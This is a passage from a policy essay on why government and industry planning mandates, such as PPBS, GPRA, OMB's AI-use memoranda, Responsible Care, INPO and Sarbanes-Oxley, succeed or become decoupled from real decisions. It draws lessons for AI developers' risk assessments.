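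According to Havens, who worked in the Budget Bureau and its successor for ten years from the mid-1960s, nobody ever properly joined PPBS to the existing budget process. Budget officers felt threatened by it, and without them the analysts produced work that seemed unreal to the people who had to put a budget together. Schick similarly concluded that the central failure was that PPBS never became part of the routines by which agencies prepared and defended their budgets.

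In the road-safety agency, the analysts might finish their paper on barriers in April and send it to the agency head, who likes it. In September the budget officer, who has never seen the paper, starts as usual from last year's figures for each bureau, and the money goes where it went before. This decoupling doesn't require bad faith, since the analysts and the budget officer have both done their jobs. The agency could show an inspector an excellent study and a budget that complied with every rule.

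Unclear ownership made the gap harder to close. Under the official instructions, managers at every level were to accept responsibility for the system, but Johnson wanted a central staff that answered to the agency head. The programme categories were also deliberately drawn up without regard to the organisation chart. For example, three bureau chiefs might share the category "reducing road deaths". If the analysts recommended moving $2 million from driver training to barriers, the chief of driver training would lose staff, and no one below the agency head would have both a reason to support the change and the authority to make it. The analysis would therefore have no effect if the agency head took little interest in it.

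Agency heads' interest in PPBS depended partly on the President. Schultze left in early 1968 and Johnson a year later, and their successors had no particular reason to defend their predecessors' reform. But according to Havens, PPBS was already cut off from the real budget while Johnson was in office, so the change of administration can't be the whole cause. It seems more likely that PPBS had so few committed users by 1969 that the new administration could drop it with little resistance. If agency heads had relied on the memoranda for decisions, some would presumably have kept demanding them, whatever the budget office said.

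### Congress and the old accounts

Congress was also unenthusiastic, because its committees voted money by account and agency and knew those accounts well. A programme structure that spread one purpose over several bureaus made it harder for a committee to see what it controlled. Schultze expected that some official budget schedules might eventually have to change to match the new categories, but in the meantime agencies had to prepare their budgets in both formats. When the two conflicted, agencies had to follow the one Congress used to appropriate money.

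Congress also had reason to distrust the analysis. Havens observed that such reforms had historically strengthened the President's ability to direct the executive branch and persuade Congress to pass his proposals. A committee chairman could reasonably assume that a study comparing barriers with driver courses would reach Congress only if it supported what the President wanted.

Congress's later behaviour also suggests that it objected less to analysis than to analysis it didn't control. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 required five-year projections of the results of Congress's decisions and gave it a single structure for setting overall spending. Havens thought that much of the Act looked suspiciously like PPBS. Congress had already given its own audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), more responsibility for analysing federal programmes in 1970. GAO's *Historical Perspective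 and Lessons Learned* (1976) compared the functions of that work to those of PPBS. This makes congressional resistance a weaker explanation for why agencies ignored their own studies, although it may explain why nobody in Congress fought to save the system.

### Was the task impossible?

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, argued in *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969) that nobody knew how to do what the system required. He thought that better staffing or a keener President would have made no difference.

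His case is clearest when the choice extends beyond road safety. An analyst can compare barriers with driver courses because both prevent deaths. But a President also has to choose between road safety and everything else, and the physical measures in Schultze's instructions included hours of Spanish broadcasts by the Voice of America, children receiving pre-school training and patients in federally supported mental hospitals. No calculation converts these into one another. People disagree about how much each is worth, and they settle the disagreement through politics.

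Ordinary budgeting is manageable because officials take last year's budget as given and argue about the changes. If an agency had $100 million and wants $105 million, the argument is mainly about the $5 million. This leaves a lot of bad spending alone, but busy people can do it without first agreeing on the purpose of government. Under PPBS, agencies were supposed to examine all their work by objective every year. Wildavsky favoured policy analysis, but thought that the demand for a complete programme structure and its paperwork was smothering it.

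Havens answered part of this by writing that very few people involved had expected a computer to distribute the budget. He found the idea of Lyndon Johnson letting technicians limit his political freedom "mind-boggling". Johnson himself had told the Cabinet that no system could make decisions for them, and he wanted more information before he made his own. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that nobody can measure Spanish broadcasts and road deaths in the same units, because a study can help a President choose without making the choice for him.

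The answer rebuts the charge that PPBS tried to replace politics better than it rebuts the charge that PPBS asked for too much analysis. Schultze's instructions covered all of an agency's work and required a memorandum on every category each year, even when there was no decision to make. An agency with ten categories and hard choices in only three still had to write ten memoranda, and the other seven took analysts' time away from the three that mattered. Wildavsky seems right on this point, and a rule requiring analysis only for large or disputed decisions could have avoided the problem.

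In *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS*, Harlow (1973) argued that the system's supporters had been naive about politics and that it had failed for exactly the reasons its early critics predicted. But he added that its productive parts could be useful without the overall framework. If so, cancelling the framework need not have done much damage.

### What survived the cancellation

In a 1976 speech that he published the following winter, Havens made the bolder claim that the analytical idea behind PPBS had outlived its administrative process of instructions, plans and memoranda. The idea was that officials should look at costs, benefits, alternatives and later years before they spent public money. In his account, the budget officers had found this useful and went on requiring it after the instructions lapsed.

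They also moved the analysis, previously a separate exercise, into the regular budget process. Havens thought PPBS became an effective part of decision-making at the same time as people stopped treating it as special, and partly for that reason.

The road-safety agency would then have had no programme memorandum in 1973. But to get $10 million for barriers, the road bureau would have had to answer the budget officer's questions about what the barriers would cost to maintain, how many deaths they would prevent and whether driver courses would prevent as many for less.

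Havens ran GAO's Program Analysis Division when he gave the speech, so he was well placed to know whether this sort of analysis had survived, but his job also rested on the belief that it was worth doing. He gave no example of a budget decision that it changed and no count of the agencies that kept it up. The evidence for survival is therefore his recollection, along with the parts of the 1974 Act that resemble PPBS. This is enough to reject the idea that the whole effort vanished in 1971, but not to show that civilian agencies spent money better afterwards.

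Havens's account helps to choose among the explanations. If the task had been impossible, budget officers wouldn't have taken up parts of it voluntarily. If the main obstacle had been a lack of presidential interest, the analysis should have faded further once the President stopped asking for it. His account best fits the explanation that the process was cut off from the budget, since the useful work would then revive once it moved to where officials made the decisions. The other causes still mattered, but this one seems to have made several of them worse. For example, analysts are scarcer when the budget officers aren't helping, and an agency head has less reason to care about a study that won't affect his budget.

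AI developers can make the same mistake. A safety team may write a careful risk assessment while a product team plans the launch from its own schedule, and nobody looks at the two documents together until it is time to compile the system card. A company does more to make risk assessment last by asking for it at the meeting where executives set the release date than by publishing a longer framework.

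Reformers kept returning to the idea under new names. Havens saw strong resemblances in management by objectives and in the proposals of his day for zero-based reviews, and in 1997 GAO placed the 1993 performance law in an almost 50-year cycle of attempts to link federal money to results. The repetition suggests that the need was real and that each version fell short of what its sponsors had promised. Havens thought overselling was part of the pattern, with supporters exaggerating a useful idea to get it adopted and officials then discarding it for failing to do things that no sensible person should have expected of it.

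### Why the Defense Department kept it

The Defense Department had most of what the civilian agencies lacked. McNamara himself used the analysis to decide which weapons to buy, so the military services had to take part or lose budget disputes. The system also began in the office of his comptroller, Charles Hitch, who was responsible for the budget. Analysts and budget officers could still disagree, but both worked for Hitch, who had to produce a single set of figures.

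Programme budgeting also suited the Defense Department's work. A submarine takes years to build and decades to operate, so a one-year budget leaves out most of its cost. The Secretary of Defense could also compare weapons with the same mission and move money between the services, while no official below the President could move it between, say, schools and farms. These advantages make the comparison with civilian agencies unfair. They also suggest that a planning mandate lasts longer where one person controls the resources and needs the plan to use them.

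PPBS lasted in the Defense Department partly because it changed. After McNamara left, his successors gave the services more say in proposing their own programmes, which made the system more acceptable to the generals and admirals but somewhat reduced central scrutiny. Since the late 1980s Congress has also required the department to submit its multi-year programme with the budget, so a new secretary can't just stop producing one.

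In 1983 a joint group from the Department of Defense and GAO found that PPBS was still an extensively developed and flexible system that supported the department's decisions, though some areas needed improvement (GAO, *The DOD Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System*, 1983). The group's general approval is somewhat weaker evidence because the department was helping to assess its own system. But the department was clearly still using PPBS. Thousands of officers and civil servants were building the defence budget with it twelve years after the civilian agencies stopped submitting their plans.

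### Sixty years later

The system developed problems despite its long use. The department later renamed it PPBE, adding "execution", and by 2021 Congress was worried enough to order a full review in its annual defence law. A bipartisan commission spent two years on the review. It had 14 commissioners and 13 full-time staff and conducted more than 400 interviews (Leggieri, *Commission Recommends DOD Budget Process Overhaul*).

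The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024) called for "significant reform" and made 28 recommendations in five areas. It wanted to replace PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. The commission's leaders, Hale and Lord (2024), told the Senate that the Defense Department faced major strategic adversaries and rapidly changing technology. Officials who must settle a budget more than a year before the money arrives will struggle to buy newly invented technology.

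The summary of the Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* calls for a process in which strategy drives the allocation of resources in a more "analytically informed" way. The commission's main aim was also the purpose of PPBS when McNamara introduced it in 1961. The Defense Department had followed the procedure for six decades, and a panel that studied it closely still thought that strategy and analysis had too little influence on spending. This partly resembles the kind of decoupling in which staff follow a policy faithfully but it achieves too little, though the commission proposed to rebuild the process and didn't claim that it had been useless.

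Some of the commission's recommendations address problems that the civilian agencies had in 1966. The Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* lists recommendations that the department keep focusing on recruiting and retaining staff, improve their training, and strengthen analysis. Evidently a large, permanent organisation can run short of capable analysts long after the founding generation has gone, even when the law requires the plan they work on.

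The last of the 28 items on the list is a team to carry out the others. The department has since published an implementation plan, according to Inside Defense's *DOD's PPBE reform implementation plan*. A simple way to track its progress is to check which reports the plan requires and whether anyone asks for them when they are late.

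## Later planning and AI risk mandates in US agencies

Johnson created PPBS by instruction, so the next administration's budget office could end it with a notice. A planning requirement written into statute should last longer because repealing it takes another vote in Congress, but officials can still file the plans for decades without using them.

Well before PPBS, in July 1949, President Truman ordered agency heads to review their operations and report their progress to the Budget Bureau, and Congress backed him with laws in 1949 and 1950. Bernstein, in *The Presidency and Management Improvement*, wrote that all these laws and orders "produced little constructive action". He considered the agencies' yearly reports essentially worthless. An advisory committee thought report writers had produced the reports without much help from the people running the programmes.

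Truman's personal attention worked better. He ended the committee's meetings by going over management problems with the relevant agency head, and many agency heads had to prepare their material from scratch. Then the Korean War dominated the committee's agenda. The Budget Bureau's staff for this work fell from about 55 in the late 1940s to about 22 in 1951, although the laws had not been repealed.

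### Three systems after PPBS

Later presidents and Congress tried again, with different legal foundations.

| | Zero-based budgeting | Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA) | Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | President Carter's instruction, 1977 | Statute of 1993, revised in 2010 | Budget office initiative under President George W. Bush, from 2002 |
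| Required steps | Describe each activity at several funding levels, then rank them | Write a multi-year plan, set yearly targets, report results | Answer about 25 questions on each programme and receive a rating |
| Lifespan | Four years | More than 30 years | About seven years |
| Why it ended or survived | The Reagan administration dropped it in 1981 | Congress revised it instead of repealing it | The Obama administration stopped it, and Congress had never made it law |
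| Effect on decisions | Little sign that it moved money | For many years, managers reported no greater use of results | Some effect on the President's proposals, little in Congress |

Under zero-based budgeting, managers were supposed to justify all their spending, not just the increase over last year. Suppose the driver-training bureau of the road-safety agency in the previous section spends $2 million a year. Its chief would describe what it could do with a minimum of $1.6 million, with the current $2 million and with $2.3 million. His superiors would rank these packages against those from the other bureaus and fund them in order until the money ran out.

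No government can rebuild its whole budget from zero every year, and agencies commonly set the minimum at a percentage of existing spending. If every bureau starts at 80%, the ranking affects only the last fifth of the budget and any growth. This is fairly close to the ordinary budgeting Wildavsky had described. Allen Schick, in *The Road from ZBB* (1978), thought agencies had adopted the system quickly because it changed the vocabulary of budgeting more than the decisions.

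GPRA ties planning to budgets less closely. The road-safety agency would write a strategic plan, set a target such as cutting deaths on rural roads by 4% the next year, and later publish the results. Missing the target would not automatically affect its budget.

The Bush administration tried to add that consequence with PART. Budget office staff scored each programme on its purpose (20% of the total), planning (10%), management (20%) and results (50%). If driver training scored 90, 80, 85 and 30, its total would be 58, which counted as "adequate" despite the poor results. Programmes without acceptable measures were rated "results not demonstrated", and about half of programmes received this rating in the first year.

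PART ratings had some influence on the President's budget, but Congress made little use of them. John Gilmour and David Lewis (2006) studied 234 programmes in *Does Performance Budgeting Work?* and found that those with better scores tended to have larger proposed budgets. This was true in departments traditionally associated with Democrats but not in the others. Good scores may have protected programmes that the administration would otherwise have cut, while the programmes it favoured didn't need that protection. According to GAO, more than 80% of the recommendations from the first round of ratings concerned a programme's design, assessment or management, so influencing budgets was only part of what PART did.

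### Reporting lasted, but use lagged

GAO's surveys of federal managers are the longest record of GPRA's effects. The share of managers who had performance measures for their programmes rose from 76% in 1997 to 89% in 2003. Their reported use of those measures in decisions hardly changed over the Act's first decade of full operation, and GAO found no general increase between 2007 and 2013. It first reported a broad rise in its 2020 survey, 27 years after Congress passed the Act.

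Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu (2012) used the surveys from 2000 and 2007 to compare managers who had been more and less involved in GPRA and PART. The more involved managers tended to make more use of performance data to refine the measures and targets themselves, but they were not much more likely to use it to solve problems or allocate resources. In the road-safety agency, for example, managers might spend a meeting improving the definition of a rural road without preventing any deaths.

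Moynihan and Lavertu found that other factors better predicted use of the data, including leaders who cared about results, supervisors who regularly discussed the data with staff, and managers with enough authority to act on it. The findings come from a survey, so they show association, not cause, but they fit Bernstein's account of Truman's meetings rather well.

The 2010 revision moved GPRA in this direction. Congress required agencies to choose a few priority goals, name an official responsible for each, and have senior leaders review progress every quarter. Moynihan and Alexander Kroll later found that managers involved in these routines reported more use of performance data in decisions. Managers who already liked data may have been more likely to take part, but this is still better evidence than there was for the yearly reports. Being a statute may have helped GPRA mainly by keeping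 it in force long enough for Congress to improve it, whereas PART and zero-based budgeting ended before that could happen.

An agency's own managers can also choose to adopt such a system. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which forecasts the weather and manages fisheries, revived programme budgeting in 2002 because many of its offices did overlapping work. West, Lindquist and Mosher-Howe (2009), in *NOAA's Resurrection of Program Budgeting*, found that the agency defined its goals more clearly and its divisions communicated better. But the process took a lot of time, some people thought it hostile to NOAA's scientific mission, and it had by then done little to shift money or responsibilities. NOAA's experience suggests that being imposed by the White House was not the only reason programme budgeting lapsed in the 1970s.

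### Two presidents' rules for agencies' own AI

In March 2024 the Biden administration's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A year later the Trump administration's OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Both cover AI that agencies use themselves, such as software that sorts benefit claims, and exclude national security systems.

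| Requirement | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventory of AI uses | Every year | Every year |
| Chief AI Officer | Every agency | Every agency, at a slightly lower minimum grade in smaller ones |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Who can exempt a use presumed to be risky | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
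| Checks after launch | Monitoring; human review and new tests at least once a year | Monitoring; periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer only; reported to OMB within 30 days | The same |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with possible extensions | 3 April 2026 |
| Uses that don't comply | Stop until they do | Safely discontinue |

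M-25-21 lists fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact, so an agency that wants software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent must test it before use and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the software reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the remaining risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the software, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, collect feedback, and give claimants a human review and an appeal where appropriate.

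The Chief AI Officer can waive one of these steps only after a written finding that the step would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. Without a waiver, an agency that skips a step must switch off the software. California's SB 53 has no such rule for frontier developers.

M-25-21 dropped the separate duty to look for unequal effects on different groups, though its impact assessment still covers civil rights and unlawful discrimination. It also dropped the requirement to notify people affected by a system. Neither M-25-21 nor the memorandum it replaced set a budget for the work. M-25-21 calls for "appropriate resources", much like the EU Code.

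Replacing M-24-10 also gave agencies another 16 months to comply. The original deadline had already passed when President Trump took office, except where OMB had granted an extension, so agencies that had missed it got a second chance.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

The duty to stop non-compliant AI uses had some effect. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Labor Department had paused or discontinued uses that didn't meet the requirements, and NASA had removed them. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and moved four others back to development or retired them. The State Department retired one use that had been in a pilot.

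The agencies' records didn't fully support some of these claims. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished and the independent review as not yet done. The State Department's inventory had no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the one deployed high-impact use hadn't met every requirement.

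Other agencies had posted no updated inventory, including the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay. But Homeland Security and Justice had more high-impact uses than any other department except Veterans Affairs. One of Homeland Security's high-impact uses is an app that lets officers photograph people and identify them from their biometrics.

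The Justice Department still hadn't posted an update when FedScoop published *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). In January, the FBI listed nine deployed high-impact AI uses but had not completed any of the risk requirements for them. Its Chief AI Officer described a review board that tests each use, so the bureau may be doing some of the required risk work without reporting it. She also said the FBI had approved 139 uses, compared with the 50 in its January inventory.

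An audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found a similar gap between practice and records. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed five deployed high-impact AI uses that help choose which tax returns to examine. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments written under older guidance. Staff told the auditors that they had checked the data for all five, but only one had testing records. The staff may well be right, but without records, nobody outside the teams can verify the other four checks and later teams can't repeat them.

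The Treasury's compliance plan for M-25-21 dates from December 2025, according to the IRS. But IRS managers told the auditors that by July 2026 the Treasury still hadn't given them guidance on carrying it out. The IRS agreed to finish the missing assessments by November 2026, seven months late. It described the tools as "currently deployed", so it evidently hadn't switched them off in April.

Agencies face no fines for failing to follow the memorandum. OMB can ask for reports, and inspectors general and GAO can publish audits. OMB also wrote that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a taxpayer couldn't rely on it in court to have an unassessed tool turned off.

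### Easier exits than a waiver

Few agencies seem to use waivers. FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention them in their inventories, and it described only one in use. The Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had classed the tool as not high-impact. Waivers could be rare because agencies are complying with the safeguards, or because they can avoid them more easily by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. That decision removes the need for a waiver, which requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB, a public summary and a new certification every year.

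Several agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact around the deadline. The Energy Department did so for both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and EPA did so for a records system. These decisions could easily be correct, since an office assistant rarely determines anyone's benefits. But across the government, agencies reported deciding that 110 uses in presumed high-impact categories weren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They accepted 445 uses as high-impact, according to GovExec (2026), so they exempted roughly one for every four they accepted.

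Most of these judgements depend on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to tell when software informs a person who then makes the decision. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the process. M-24-10 had already used the same "principal basis" test, but only the Chief AI Officer could grant an exemption, and only after a risk assessment.

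The share of AI uses that agencies counted as risky fell from roughly 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, but the number of risky uses rose by about 100, from about 340. The share fell because the total number of uses grew faster, from about 2,133 to about 3,600, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). NASA alone added more than 400 uses, mostly because it began to report research.

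In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that four common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. One is supporting the evaluation of individual applicants, although M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, an official must independently review the applicant's record for the exception to apply. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact.

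Suppose a hiring official gets 400 applications with AI summaries. Reading each original for ten minutes would take her about 67 hours. If she reads only the summaries, the agency must give the applicants the full set of safeguards, but the paperwork might look the same either way. Busy officials will be tempted to skip the originals, especially after staff cuts. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that an Agriculture Department IT official considered human review of AI unsustainable because of such cuts. An exemption that depends on human review needs some check that the review happens, such as having auditors compare the official's notes with the original application in a sample of cases.

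### What the statutes protected

Federal law requires agencies to publish the yearly AI inventory and to update their compliance plans every two years until 2036. Both requirements survived the change of administration. The Chief AI Officers, the minimum practices and the duty to stop also survived, although no statute specifies them. Trump revoked the Biden order that had created the officers, but his budget office then told agencies to keep them.

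The AI in Government Act of 2020 probably helped indirectly. It requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so the new administration had to replace M-24-10 with something, and editing the old text was easier than starting again. Agencies had also spent a year appointing officers and building procedures. And the inventory began with an order from the last days of Trump's first term, so it wasn't tied to one party in the way that zero-based budgeting was tied to Carter. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the continuity shows widespread support for guardrails. That may be true of the principle, but the administration loosened the rules on exemptions and pilots, where supporting guardrails would have been more of a burden.

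The Small Business Administration ignored a legal duty to publish an inventory of its AI uses for years without any apparent penalty. GAO found that it had published none for any year from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. The agency's first inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses, all at an early stage, so the public had probably missed little. In September its inspector general was still telling it to set up an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had required the board by July 2025.

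## Planning mandates in private firms, and how firms differ from agencies

The Small Business Administration could skip its AI inventory for years because it faced no fines and couldn't go bankrupt. Chemical plants, listed companies and AI developers all risk fines and lawsuits, and face pressure from insurers and investors. Planning rules for private firms may therefore be closer precedents for AI developers than programme budgeting. Researchers have also measured the effects of these rules better, mainly because factories report their pollution and listed companies publish accounts.

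### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws, over a period when the laws came into force. This design removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as better equipment reaching every state at once.

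Plants covered by the laws cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a solvent instead of treating the waste afterwards. But Bennear could no longer detect the effect beyond about six years after a law's adoption.

The fading fits the incentive model in Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation*. If an order to plan works mainly by uncovering savings a firm had overlooked, the first few plans will find most of them. But staff may also have started copying the previous plan, or plants in other states may have caught up. Which explanation is right matters for AI developers. Their hazards change with every model, so they shouldn't run out of cheap improvements as quickly as a paint factory, but their staff can copy last year's risk assessment just as easily.

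Reported pollution is also an imperfect measure. A plant must report a chemical to the federal Toxics Release Inventory if it uses more than 10,000 pounds of it in a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds and releases a fifth of it, or 2,100 pounds. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its true releases fall by only 120 pounds, but its reported releases fall to zero. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, reported that such thresholds could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases in Massachusetts. Ranking plants by their reported releases could put them in the wrong quarter of the list 45% of the time.

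This is a reason for caution about the 30%, and about any count that relies on what firms choose to report. It doesn't overturn Bennear's result, because the federal threshold applied in every state and would bias her comparison only if the planning laws pushed more plants just below it. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later study of state prevention programmes, adds that better monitoring can make reported releases go up or down, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. Similarly, a rise in the AI incidents counted in California's yearly summaries might mean more accidents or more honest reporting by developers.

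Stavins and Miller largely agree with Coglianese and Lazer about when compulsory planning suits an industry, but add that it is more likely to be cost-effective when the size of the risk is uncertain. Frontier AI also meets that condition, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether the planning worked.

### Promises made under inspection and under threat

Some companies promise to monitor their own compliance even though no law requires it. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that looks for its own violations, reports them promptly and corrects them can receive a much smaller penalty. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones kept their promises.

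Short and Toffel examined surveillance and threats separately, though people usually group them together as enforcement. Plants were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel attribute this to motivation. A manager who signs up to escape a penalty has achieved that aim by signing, whereas one who volunteers may see self-policing as worthwhile, and regular inspections help to keep it on the agenda.

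Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation worked worst at the plants where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

These are associations, and regulators don't choose plants at random. Plants that volunteered without a threat may have been keener from the start, and regulators may have threatened plants that were already in trouble. Still, the result raises doubts about California's approach. SB 53 threatens developers with penalties, but no state official routinely visits them or reads their test logs. Illinois will come closer to the conditions that Short and Toffel found favourable when its yearly audits begin in 2028.

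### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with very little inspection or punishment. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when some of its members fail to regulate themselves. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

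In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, but it did not specify how much a company had to reduce pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices.

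Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox measured the results using emissions reports from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

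Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more for their size and sector. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about two among members. Members also improved more slowly on King and Lenox's measure of performance relative to the rest of the sector.

King and Lenox are cautious about whether the programme did harm. When they controlled for permanent differences between companies, the negative effect on relative performance was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. It is safer to conclude that membership didn't speed up improvement. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have described its members'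 progress truthfully and still misled people about the programme's effect.

Membership may even have protected poor performers. If every company can display the same commitment, customers and regulators find it harder to tell which ones mean it. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", and a published AI safety framework could be one for a developer that never uses it.

By 2002, the industry had tightened the programme by replacing the codes with a management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving the programme, according to a federal report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. King argues that effective programmes use outside pressure to discipline members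 and often have third parties check compliance.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The companies that ran US nuclear reactors feared for their collective reputation after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other operators, to watch people work and examine records. INPO rates the plant and keeps the rating from the public, but chief executives learn at a meeting of their peers how their plants compare.

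A bad INPO rating can raise an operator's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets them. It can also lead to government action. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators knew that the NRC might intervene if they ignored their peers.

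Operators also share liability under the Price-Anderson Act. If one reactor causes damage beyond its own insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute, now up to a maximum of well over $100 million per reactor. When INPO began, however, the maximum was only $5 million, so the operators' first motive was more likely the fear that another accident would turn the public against every plant or bring much harsher regulation.

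Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged INPO highly successful. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably helped a good deal, but its effect can't be separated from those of tighter NRC rules and operators' growing experience over the same period. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

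Peer inspectors also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had been developing for years, even though both a regulator and peer inspectors oversaw the plant.

AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few developers, and one company's disaster could bring regulation for all. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies with regulated prices. They could show a visiting engineer nearly everything because the engineer's employer wasn't competing for their customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn secrets worth a great deal to OpenAI. A peer-inspection body for AI would probably need its own permanent inspectors, with strict limits on their moving to competitors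 of the companies they inspect.

### Audited controls under Sarbanes-Oxley

Financial reporting offers the best precedent for compulsory audits of a company's internal processes. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting each year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

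A control might be a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also send it. The auditor examines how the rule is supposed to work and then tests a sample of payments. If the company has a flaw in its controls serious enough that a large error in its accounts could go unnoticed, it must disclose a "material weakness". An ordinary audit instead checks whether this year's accounts are right. A company can have accurate accounts and a material weakness, much as an AI developer can release a harmless model after skipping its tests.

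In a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) survey conducted in 2008 and 2009, companies with audited controls reported that compliance cost an average of $2.87 million a year before the rules changed in 2007 and $2.33 million a year afterwards. The drop followed a new auditing standard that let auditors concentrate on the most important controls. Even the lower figure is more than twice the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

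Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay compliance, so *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev 2010) compares firms just above and below that threshold. Firms that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, but their audit fees roughly doubled, and the requirement reduced the market value of small firms. This is good evidence about small companies near the threshold, but much weaker evidence about a company the size of Google, for which the fixed costs are trivial.

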